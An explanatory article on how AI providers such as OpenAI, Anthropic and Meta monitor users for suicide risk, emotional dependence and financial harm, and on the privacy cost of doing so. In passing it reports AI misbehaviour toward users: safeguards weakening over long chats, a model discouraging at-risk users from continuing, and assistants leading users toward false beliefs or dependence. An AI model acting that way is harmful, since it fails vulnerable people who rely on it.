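# The privacy cost of AI systems that monitor users for their own protection

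## What does it mean for an AI system to watch its users for their own good?

Protective monitoring means watching a person's behaviour or words to detect harm to that same person and act on it. Parents do this with their children, banks do it with their customers, and companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, now do it with their users. Their software scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, and OpenAI also estimates how many users are becoming too attached to ChatGPT. All users lose some privacy, because the software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few people in trouble.

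A user might write to an assistant after midnight most nights for two months, at first asking about sleep and a job search. After a few weeks, the user says the assistant is easier to talk to than friends are, and mentions skipping a dinner to stay in and chat with it. Later the user loses the month's rent on a betting site and borrows money to try to win it back. One night the user wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. Nobody who knows the user has seen any of this, but the provider has every message and the time it was sent, and its software could pick out despair, growing dependence and reckless spending.

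The signs of depression in chat histories are weaker than summaries suggest. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found more late-night use among participants who scored higher on a depression questionnaire, but the data could not show why they turned to ChatGPT at night. Even in the higher-scoring group, conversations about mental health made up only 5.7% of use, compared with 3.1% among participants with lower scores.

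The user above is invented, but NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a real case. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they, her best friend and her therapist did not know how bad things were. Months later the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation in which Sophie had told everything to a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry.

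### Protection and the other reasons to watch

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person for a particular reason, and says that the reason is probably the most basic ethical question about it. A supermarket tracks purchases through a loyalty card to sell more, while an AI provider trains its next model on users' conversations to improve its product. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) warns that users' emotional disclosures are liable to end up in such training data, and that many users wrongly believe medical privacy law covers their chats.

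Providers also monitor users to catch wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag conversations and trained staff read them in context. OpenAI can then ban the user, and it contacts the police if the danger to others is imminent and credible. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and she was arrested.

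Protective monitoring differs from other monitoring because it is meant to benefit the person being watched, which makes it close to care. Sekerakova Burikova and Valkovicova (2024) note in *Introduction to the Thematic Issue* that carers of many kinds monitor and control the people they look after, and hold that good care should enhance those people's dignity and autonomy. By that standard, monitoring needs more than a kind motive to count as good care.

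In practice, protection and enforcement overlap. The same sort of software can process the same messages for both purposes, and one record can serve both. Cheon and colleagues distinguish alerts, which go to guardians, chosen contacts or crisis services and mostly lead to care, from referrals to the state, which can lead to an investigation. The distinction is useful, but it is based on who receives the information, and monitoring meant to protect a user can lead to either. For example, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

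### Crisis, dependence and financial harm

A crisis is an acute danger to life or health, chiefly suicide, but also self-harm or a psychotic episode. Dependence, or emotional reliance, is attachment to an assistant that displaces relationships or obligations, or harms well-being. Financial harm means losing more money than a person can afford through gambling, fraud or compulsive spending.

Crises develop faster than dependence or financial harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation. If someone reads an alert the next morning, it may be too late to help, or the user may no longer need help. Dependence builds over weeks or months. People can lose money in one night, or gradually while hiding the losses from everyone, including themselves.

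The harms also leave different traces. Users sometimes state suicidal intent explicitly. Dependence rarely shows in any one message, and it resembles enthusiasm. Someone who spends three hours a day with an assistant may be lonely or may be writing a novel. Financial harm shows up best in transactions, which an assistant doesn't normally see unless the user connects an account or shops through it. Otherwise, the assistant has only what the user mentions.

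How much evidence a provider should want before it acts depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Death is irreversible, so there is a case for acting on a weak signal of possible suicide. A person can recover from dependence, though they may not regain the friendships or job they lost in the meantime, and a debt can take years to repay. There is usually time to ask a user openly about dependence, which makes covert analysis harder to defend.

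Rough numbers exist for the first two harms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. NPR calculated that, with 900 million users, 0.15% comes to over 1.35 million people a week. The announcement had no category for financial harm.

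### Five steps: collect, infer, decide, intervene, retain

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how tools evaluate users from their data in *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* The guidance divides the process into input, analysis, output and application, and adds that services usually record the result. For protective monitoring, the same sequence is easier to follow as five steps.

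The provider first collects material, which can be one message, a whole conversation, several conversations, the history of an account or signals from outside it. The privacy question is how much the provider needs to read, and about whom. A user who describes a sister's overdose also gives the provider information about the sister, who hasn't consented.

Then software infers something about the user, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts messages, conversations or accounts into categories. It might label the remark about disappearing "possible suicide risk" rather than "none". The result is inferred data, which is information about a person that a system concludes and the person never stated. Another example is the label "probably depressed", inferred from two months of midnight messages. The ICO explains that under British law, a service that sets out to infer a person's health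 condition is processing specially protected information, even when the inference is wrong.

The third step is to decide whether the inference warrants attention. For example, if the classifier puts the risk at 0.7 and the provider has set the threshold at 0.6, the system flags the account and adds it to a list. The question at this step is who gets to see the conversation. Software working alone exposes it to fewer people but misreads jokes and fiction. A human reviewer may catch those mistakes, but then a stranger has read the conversation.

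The intervention that follows a flag can range from showing the user a helpline number to telling a relative or the police. Calling a parent discloses information about the user that the user can't take back, whereas a banner on the user's own screen discloses nothing to anyone else. The provider therefore has to consider who will learn of the flag and whether the user agreed to that.

Last, the provider may keep a record. If it does, the questions are how long the record lasts and whether anyone can put it to a secondary use, a purpose other than the one for which the provider collected it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time (it gave no figure) and uses only for serious safety concerns. The notes cover harm to others as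 well as self-harm. They are useful because warning signs can be scattered over separate chats, and a system without memory can't connect them. But they also keep information about a person after the bad evening that prompted it has passed.

### How detection goes wrong

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users in a week and 15 of them are at risk of suicide. The base rate, the share of monitored users who are at risk, is 0.15%. A classifier scans all 10,000 accounts and flags 100 users, 12 of whom are at risk.

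The other 88 flags are false positives, raised on people who are not at risk. One might be on a novelist whose character takes an overdose. Anthropic deliberately has its classifier flag fictional scenarios about suicide, which seems defensible when the only consequence is a banner with a helpline. The three people at risk whom the system missed are false negatives. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, describes how this happens when a chatbot detects a direct statement of suicidal intent but misses an indirect one, such as the remark about disappearing.

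Precision is the share of flagged people who are at risk, here 12 out of 100, or 12%. Recall is the share of people at risk whom the system flags, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. Improving one tends to worsen the other. If a provider lowers the threshold for flagging, the system will find more of the people at risk but also flag more people who aren't. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

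All these figures depend on what "at risk" means, and the term is imprecise. OpenAI's 0.15% counts people who wrote certain things, whether or not they would go on to attempt suicide, and the company calls its methods provisional. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. So even if a system correctly flags people as high-risk, nearly all of them would not die by suicide in that time. The strongest predictor is a past attempt or past self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Giving them access might make predictions more accurate, but it would mean handing over medical records.

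### The dilemma

After Rottenberg's death, her family found on a laptop what she had told ChatGPT. The company had stored those conversations for months. A therapist who knew of an imminent danger would have had a duty to break confidentiality, and it is hard to explain to a bereaved parent why a company with the same information should ignore it. It is less clear what monitoring the conversations would have achieved. ChatGPT did recommend the American crisis line to her, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she is right, helping her daughter would have taken more than noticing the danger.

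The sensitivity of what people write to AI systems weighs against monitoring users. Altman wrote that AI conversations may be among the most personally sensitive accounts anyone will ever have, and he wanted them to have the legal protection given to talks with a doctor or lawyer. In the same post, he allowed for human review when someone's life is under threat. OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it might report threats against others to the police but was not then reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

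Cheon and colleagues give a reason to think that scanning can reduce a user's privacy even though the assistant already has to process every message to reply. Once detection starts, the purpose changes from answering the user to assessing them, and the conversation can be flagged. If staff review it, a person reads words that the user wrote to a machine. The ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?* points out that people may expect some safety measures online without expecting the type or extent of analysis that profiling involves.

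The privacy objection is partly a safety objection. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Some of them talk to a chatbot because it seems private. If they come to believe that it reports on them, they may stop telling it anything, and the provider would lose both their trust and the warning signs it was monitoring for. Much of the argument for monitoring depends on how many people would stop talking, which is an empirical question.

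### What gambling, banking and content moderation can teach

Other industries have faced similar problems for longer. Gambling companies record what their customers do minute by minute, and they earn money from the behaviour that may be hurting those customers. A company whose users can't stop using its AI assistant is in the same awkward position. Banks see wages, rent and bets together, and British regulation asks them to look after vulnerable customers, people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Both industries work mostly with numbers. Their records show that a customer lost £2,000, even if they don't show what the loss means to that person, whereas a user who tells an AI system "I can't do this any more" could be talking about a marriage or a spreadsheet.

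Content moderation, the screening of what people post on online platforms, is a closer comparison, since platforms have scanned text for suicide risk. But people write posts for others to read. Cheon and colleagues compare conversations with AI to posts, private messages and confidential counselling, and find that none quite fits. People tell an assistant the kind of thing they would tell a counsellor, but no professional in the exchange owes them confidentiality, and the company stores what they say much as a platform stores posts.

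An assistant also influences how much its users reveal. Experimental work cited in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* found that users disclose more on sensitive subjects when a chatbot appears to disclose things about itself. Unlike a bank statement, which would exist whether or not anyone checked it, much of what an assistant's provider monitors exists only because the assistant encouraged the user to go on.

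## How do assistants detect a crisis, and what happens next?

A message about suicide may go through both the model that writes the assistant's replies and a separate classifier, which the user never talks to. The model's reply stays in the conversation, but a flag from the classifier can lead to a banner on the screen, a staff member reading the chat, or a text message to the user's parent.

An assistant and the company's monitoring system do not always work as one, so a sensible reply from the assistant doesn't prove that the monitoring has detected anything. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer asked ChatGPT about Trusted Contact, the feature through which OpenAI can alert a user's friend, and ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, reports a more serious gap in *ChatGPT for Teens*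 (2026). Its testers registered accounts as adults and then wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the version for teenagers.

### What the model does by itself

During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for suitable answers. It also includes guidance on sensitive subjects in the system prompt, a set of instructions that Claude processes before every conversation on Claude.ai. Claude is supposed to respond with compassion and point the user towards a helpline, a professional or a friend. In December 2025 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced. The model replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that unfolded over several messages.

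Other companies have the same trouble with long conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI found its safeguards weakened as a conversation went on. They also cite an experiment by Judd and colleagues on an openly available model, OLMo-2-32b. As the user showed more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

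Newer versions of an assistant don't always respond better to a crisis. Common Sense Media ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. For prompts that its psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% after it (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*), but it more often urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals.

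A better reply doesn't further reduce the user's privacy, because no additional person or system learns anything. But it only reaches someone who is still looking at the screen. To involve anyone else in helping the user, the company needs a detection system and a rule for handling its flags.

### Anthropic's banner

On Claude.ai, an Anthropic classifier separate from Claude scans conversations as they happen. If it detects possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the app shows a banner with crisis services for the user's region. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of helplines.

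The user can dismiss the banner, and Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says it won't appear again for about two hours. Accepting or ignoring the offer doesn't affect the user's account. Anthropic doesn't send the helpline the conversation or any account details, so a user who calls has to explain everything again.

The classifier is broad because Anthropic would rather offer support to people who don't need it than miss someone who does. The company's protocol covers fiction, as well as people who ask how to help somebody else in distress. If each flag led to a phone call instead of a banner, some of the calls would be about novelists and worried parents.

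The two-hour pause also means that someone whose state gets much worse an hour after the first banner won't see a second one and has only Claude's replies for guidance.

The banner can now also offer a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the tool, which takes about five minutes, needs no account and receives no data from Claude. This partly answers a criticism by Saltz and Leibowicz, who point out that telling people to call a crisis line is not a safety plan. However, the banner appears when people may feel worst, and Anthropic advises them to write the plan when they feel a little steadier.

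Anthropic has a second procedure for concerns raised outside the automated system, such as reports from users or third parties. Its staff assess how specific and imminent the danger is. The protocol doesn't list the actions they can take, so users can't tell from it what Anthropic might do.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact is an opt-in ChatGPT feature that adds people to the process. OpenAI began releasing it on 7 May 2026 and described the steps in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user nominates one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature stays off unless they accept within a week.

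If the automated monitoring later flags something the user writes as a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message or WhatsApp, or in the app.

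In the notice, OpenAI names the user, gives suicide as the general reason and asks the contact to get in touch with the user, but doesn't include a transcript. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide and assures them that they are not solely responsible for the person's safety. The user gives OpenAI the contact's name, email address and sometimes phone number before the contact has agreed to anything. OpenAI keeps data about the contact, including these details and whether the contact accepted.

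OpenAI has adjusted the scheme since May. It first described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its guidance, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, now refers only to suicide. In the same guidance, OpenAI promises that unless ChatGPT has told the user about a possible notification, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact. This unusually firm commitment doesn't cover separate reviews for other reasons, such as threats to other people.

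The feature works only on personal accounts, not on those that an employer or school provides. NPR reported in September that it wasn't available in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Users have to opt in, so the feature can only help people who know it exists. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a prompt to set it up.

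Unlike Anthropic's banner, Trusted Contact can lead someone to check on the user in person, but it is slower and exposes more of the user's information. The banner appears during the conversation, whereas a notice goes out only after a review, and the contact then has to see it. Trusted Contact also protects the user's privacy from the contact much better than from the company, because the contact gets only a couple of sentences, while a reviewer the user didn't choose may read the conversation.

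### Alerts to parents

OpenAI first built a version for families. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and safety alerts are on by default. Either can end the link at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

The alerts to parents began in September 2025 and at first covered self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI also began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's account over violent activity, and in August it added alerts for eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before an alert goes out, but the process for banned accounts may differ. Parents learn the type of concern and may get links to support, but they don't see any of the conversation.

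Adults with a trusted contact get a warning before anyone reviews what they wrote. OpenAI describes no such warning for teenagers, who may first learn of a flag from a parent. OpenAI gives no reason for withholding one, but a possible reason is that some teenagers might unlink the account before the alert went out.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *자녀 보호 기능 소개* ("Introducing parental controls", 2025), argued that alerting a parent by mistake was better than staying silent. Meta made the same choice for Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in teenagers' chats, and staff review every flagged chat before the company alerts a parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools. The reviewers can remove obvious mistakes, such as a school essay about suicide, but when the teenager's intent is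 ambiguous, Meta sends the alert anyway.

Common Sense Media tested whether OpenAI's alerts arrive. Its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. They explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert came. Over several weeks of broader testing, they received four alerts. Two came from an account in use before the August launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The other two came from an account in use after the launch, within an hour of tests on the topic, and neither included the time of the conversation that triggered it.

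Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it because the new accounts differed from those that produced alerts in more than their history. The new accounts were all on the free tier, while the alerts came from paid accounts. OpenAI also responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, though others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

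Whatever the cause, a parent who has linked accounts can't assume their child is safe because no alert has arrived. When Common Sense Media evaluated mental health apps made for teenagers, the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

### Guessing who is a teenager

These protections depend on knowing which users are under 18, but people can lie about their date of birth. OpenAI therefore estimates age from behaviour. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The estimate also takes into account the age the user gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, but it can override that age.

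If the system flags a user as possibly under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age, so where verification is available, an adult who objects to being profiled can end it by giving Persona a selfie or ID.

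Age prediction is an example of a system that monitors the account instead of responding to what the user says, so it can classify someone who has never mentioned their age. Apparently, it can also fail to react when a user does state it. Fowler reports that testers using accounts registered to adults sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, then gave their age outright. None of the accounts switched. A week may be too short for a method that relies on patterns over time, and a handful of test accounts can't show how often it identifies real teenagers.

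If ChatGPT correctly guesses that a user is a minor, it switches on the content protections, but alerts to a parent still require a linked account. ChatGPT is also meant to be more cautious with a 15-year-old who is honest about their age. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude.ai. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it once it has confirmed that the user is a minor.

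### Who learns what

The possible interventions can be ranked by how far information about the user travels.

| Intervention | Who learns what | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | Nobody new; the model responds to what is already in the chat | The user sees the reply but may not know what prompted it |
| Banner | The company's software labels the conversation; no outsider learns anything | Yes, the banner is on the screen |
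| Routing to another model | A second model processes the conversation | Not necessarily |
| Human review | Staff learn what the user wrote | Under Trusted Contact, yes, beforehand; OpenAI describes no warning for parental alerts |
| Notice to a relative or friend | That person learns the type of concern, without a transcript | Under Trusted Contact, yes, beforehand; OpenAI describes no warning to teenagers |
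| Notice to the authorities | Emergency services learn who may be in danger and why | Meta describes no advance notice in its plans |

Routing is the least visible of these. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 announcement on sensitive conversations that it was moving such conversations from other models to safer ones. A user might notice only a change of tone. The loss of privacy is small because the conversation stays with the same company, but the user may never learn that the company made this decision about them.

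The biggest increase in intrusion comes when the conversation goes from being processed by software to being read by a person. After that, consent can matter more than a step's position in the table. A notice to a friend the user picked, sent after a warning, may feel less intrusive than a review by strangers that the user never learns about.

In practice, most companies stay near the top of the table. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI developers as of February 2026. All except DeepSeek had a policy on suicide and self-harm, and most pointed users to crisis services. They differed on what else the assistant should do. ChatGPT offered grounding exercises, which direct attention to the immediate surroundings, whereas Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation. The companies were less consistent in documenting how they detect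 a crisis and how they judge whether their response worked.

A follow-up that June, Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026), identified six common types of intervention. It also described problems that the companies share. Their predictions of suicide are weak, and privacy risks limit how much data a company can use to improve them. Handing users over to human care is also hard, partly because some would rather keep talking to the AI.

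Google had already made that handover easier in April, when *An update on our mental health work* introduced a "one-touch" connection to a crisis hotline for conversations in which Gemini recognises a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. According to Tolomia (2026), in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, the user can call, text, chat or visit the hotline's website from a card that, once used, stays on screen as the conversation continues. Anthropic's banner, by contrast, goes quiet after it appears. In both cases the user decides whether to make contact.

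Meta plans to take that decision away from users in the most urgent cases. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police, but in July 2026 Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in the previous year. The plan covers adults as well as teenagers, and Meta mentions no opt-in.

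## Can usage patterns reveal dependence or financial harm?

A single message can trigger a crisis banner, but dependence and overspending emerge from many messages and purchases that each look ordinary. Many people tell an assistant about a bad day or place a bet. This becomes concerning when someone does it every night, has stopped calling a friend they used to call, or is betting three times what they bet in the spring. To notice these changes, a provider has to keep a history of the person and compare this month with earlier ones.

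Detecting less urgent harms, such as dependence, requires more intrusive monitoring than detecting a crisis. A crisis classifier can, in principle, process a message, show a helpline number and discard the result. A system that looks for dependence has to store something about every user for weeks, because nobody knows in advance whose history will matter. Even those records may not be enough. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) warns that harm from repeated use may not occur within a single conversation, and may not be visible in the user's exchanges with the model at all.

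### Six signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | Why it could matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Total time spent | Use may be crowding out work, sleep or other people | The user codes or studies with the assistant all day |
| Hour of day | Late-night use can go with insomnia or low mood | Night shifts, a new baby, travel |
| Session length | The user may find it hard to stop | A long document or a stubborn problem |
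| Expressions of attachment | The assistant may be replacing a friend or partner | Politeness, a joke, role-play |
| Withdrawal from others | The user may be giving up relationships | Exams, illness, leaving a bad relationship |
| Repeated requests for reassurance | The user may be losing trust in their own judgement | A hard decision in which the facts keep changing |

The first three come from timestamps, so a provider can collect them without analysing what anyone wrote, but they are very hard to interpret. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, late-night use was associated with higher depression scores, but a nurse on night shifts would produce the same timestamps.

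For the other three, software has to analyse the conversation, and the same words can still indicate either harm or benefit. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes someone who sees chatbots as a place to practise and build confidence before talking to others. Other people in the same discussions warned about dependency. A shy user who confides in an assistant for weeks might be withdrawing from people or gaining the confidence to approach them.

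### What heavy use predicts

The largest early evidence comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, Phang and colleagues ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them. Five classifiers each checked every conversation for a broad theme, such as loneliness or possible dependence. If one found its theme, narrower classifiers checked for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. The study focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of them with heavy users, defined as anyone who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

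Even among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority seldom or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional cues were concentrated in the top tenth of these users, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. When Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users over time, the cues mostly held steady or became less frequent, but they increased in a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

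The researchers also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend, and heavy users were only slightly more likely to do so. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real, at least among people willing to fill in a survey.

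The researchers in this study kept only the classifiers' labels and discarded the text, and no employee read the conversations. But to follow users over time, they had to attach the labels to each user's internal identifier. A list of the dates on which a user seemed lonely or dependent is sensitive inferred data, and a provider that monitored for dependence would need something like it for every user.

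*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the linked randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

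Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. However, participants chose how long to chat, so this is a correlation, and those who socialised less at the outset also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The link is also too weak for a provider to reliably flag individual users by hours alone. Phang and colleagues put the correlation between time spent and change in socialising at −0.217, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people.

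Emotional conversation was a poor guide to dependence. For a given amount of use, people assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more dependence. A classifier tuned to emotional language could therefore miss people who depend on ChatGPT for other things.

Participants' average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the fall. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an assistant.

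A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), varied use itself by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03, so not overwhelming evidence), spent more time socialising, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI. This is awkward for monitoring because 84.4% of participants said they mainly used AI for productivity. Some reported that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. If assistants reduce human contact in this way, the transcripts would show work on spreadsheets and emails, and monitoring them for signs of attachment would miss the problem.

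Longer studies also depend on information that usage data lacks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy social use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because those users spent less time with people in person. But the follow-up survey measured current use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may equally have withdrawn and turned to the app. Either way, the most informative measure was time spent with other people, which a chatbot company can't observe unless users mention it.

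### Reliance in real conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for harm they could link to the AI, such as distress or lost confidence. They found at least one of the behaviours in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but harm in only 12 (10.5%).

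Even if all 12 harmful transcripts were among those 72, five in six of the transcripts with a sign of overreliance contained no visible harm. This is partly because the signs are broad. The two most common were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is much of what people use these apps for.

One woman in the study treated her chatbot as a romantic partner. She told it she felt guilty for not making enough time for it, which the annotators counted as distress. She also told it that it had helped keep her alive. If a provider had discouraged the relationship, she might have felt less guilty but also lost that support.

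Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether openly available AI models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. At least one set-up did acceptably on 12 of them. The models missed every instance of the other two, compulsive return to the chatbot and statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, which are arguably the closest to what "dependence" means. But there were only six instances of the two combined, too few to establish how well software would do with more examples. Compulsive return also tends to show across sessions rather than within one, and the human annotators agreed less about it than about any other behaviour.

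The test was easier than a provider's task would be. One in five messages contained the target behaviour, far more than in ordinary use. The researchers had also manually removed 41 of the original 155 transcripts because they were purely role-play. A provider would have to use software to recognise fiction or pay staff to read users' romantic role-play.

Anthropic's data covers far more people but contains much less about each one. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They focused on disempowerment, meaning that an assistant leads a user towards false beliefs, or takes over moral judgements and decisions that the user would later wish they had made alone. They also rated attachment and reliance from none to severe. Attachment is mild when using the AI is a pleasant routine, and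 severe when the user's sense of identity depends on it. A user with severe reliance might say they can't get through the day without the AI.

Severe cases were rare, though each type appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, and a provider might well want to intervene in moderate cases but not mild ones.

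To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and reported only overall patterns. This is much less intrusive than following individuals, but it meant they couldn't distinguish someone who had depended on Claude for months from someone having one terrible evening. Providers also can't wait for users to complain. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

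### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI's taxonomy of emotional reliance, a guide to sensitive conversations and how the model should respond, defines concerning use by its damage to the rest of the user's life, for example exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Enjoying ChatGPT or using it often doesn't count. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that heightened attachment appeared in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages.

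This seems like the right place to draw the line, but it is hard to tell from a chat whether someone has crossed it. Missed dinners and neglected work happen outside the chat, so OpenAI can count them only if the user mentions them. The estimate probably misses people who hide the damage or haven't noticed it yet.

Using AI for companionship would be a far worse criterion on its own. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them (33%) had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. A rule that flagged companionship would therefore flag a third of these young people, and nearly four in five of those flagged would have a strong in-person friendship even if everyone without one used an AI companion. Those who used AI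 as a friend did report more loneliness, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

OpenAI's main remedy was to retrain the model, which works without keeping a file on the user. If a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, ChatGPT should now reply warmly, encourage human connection and ask what makes these conversations feel easier. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o on 507 difficult conversations about reliance.

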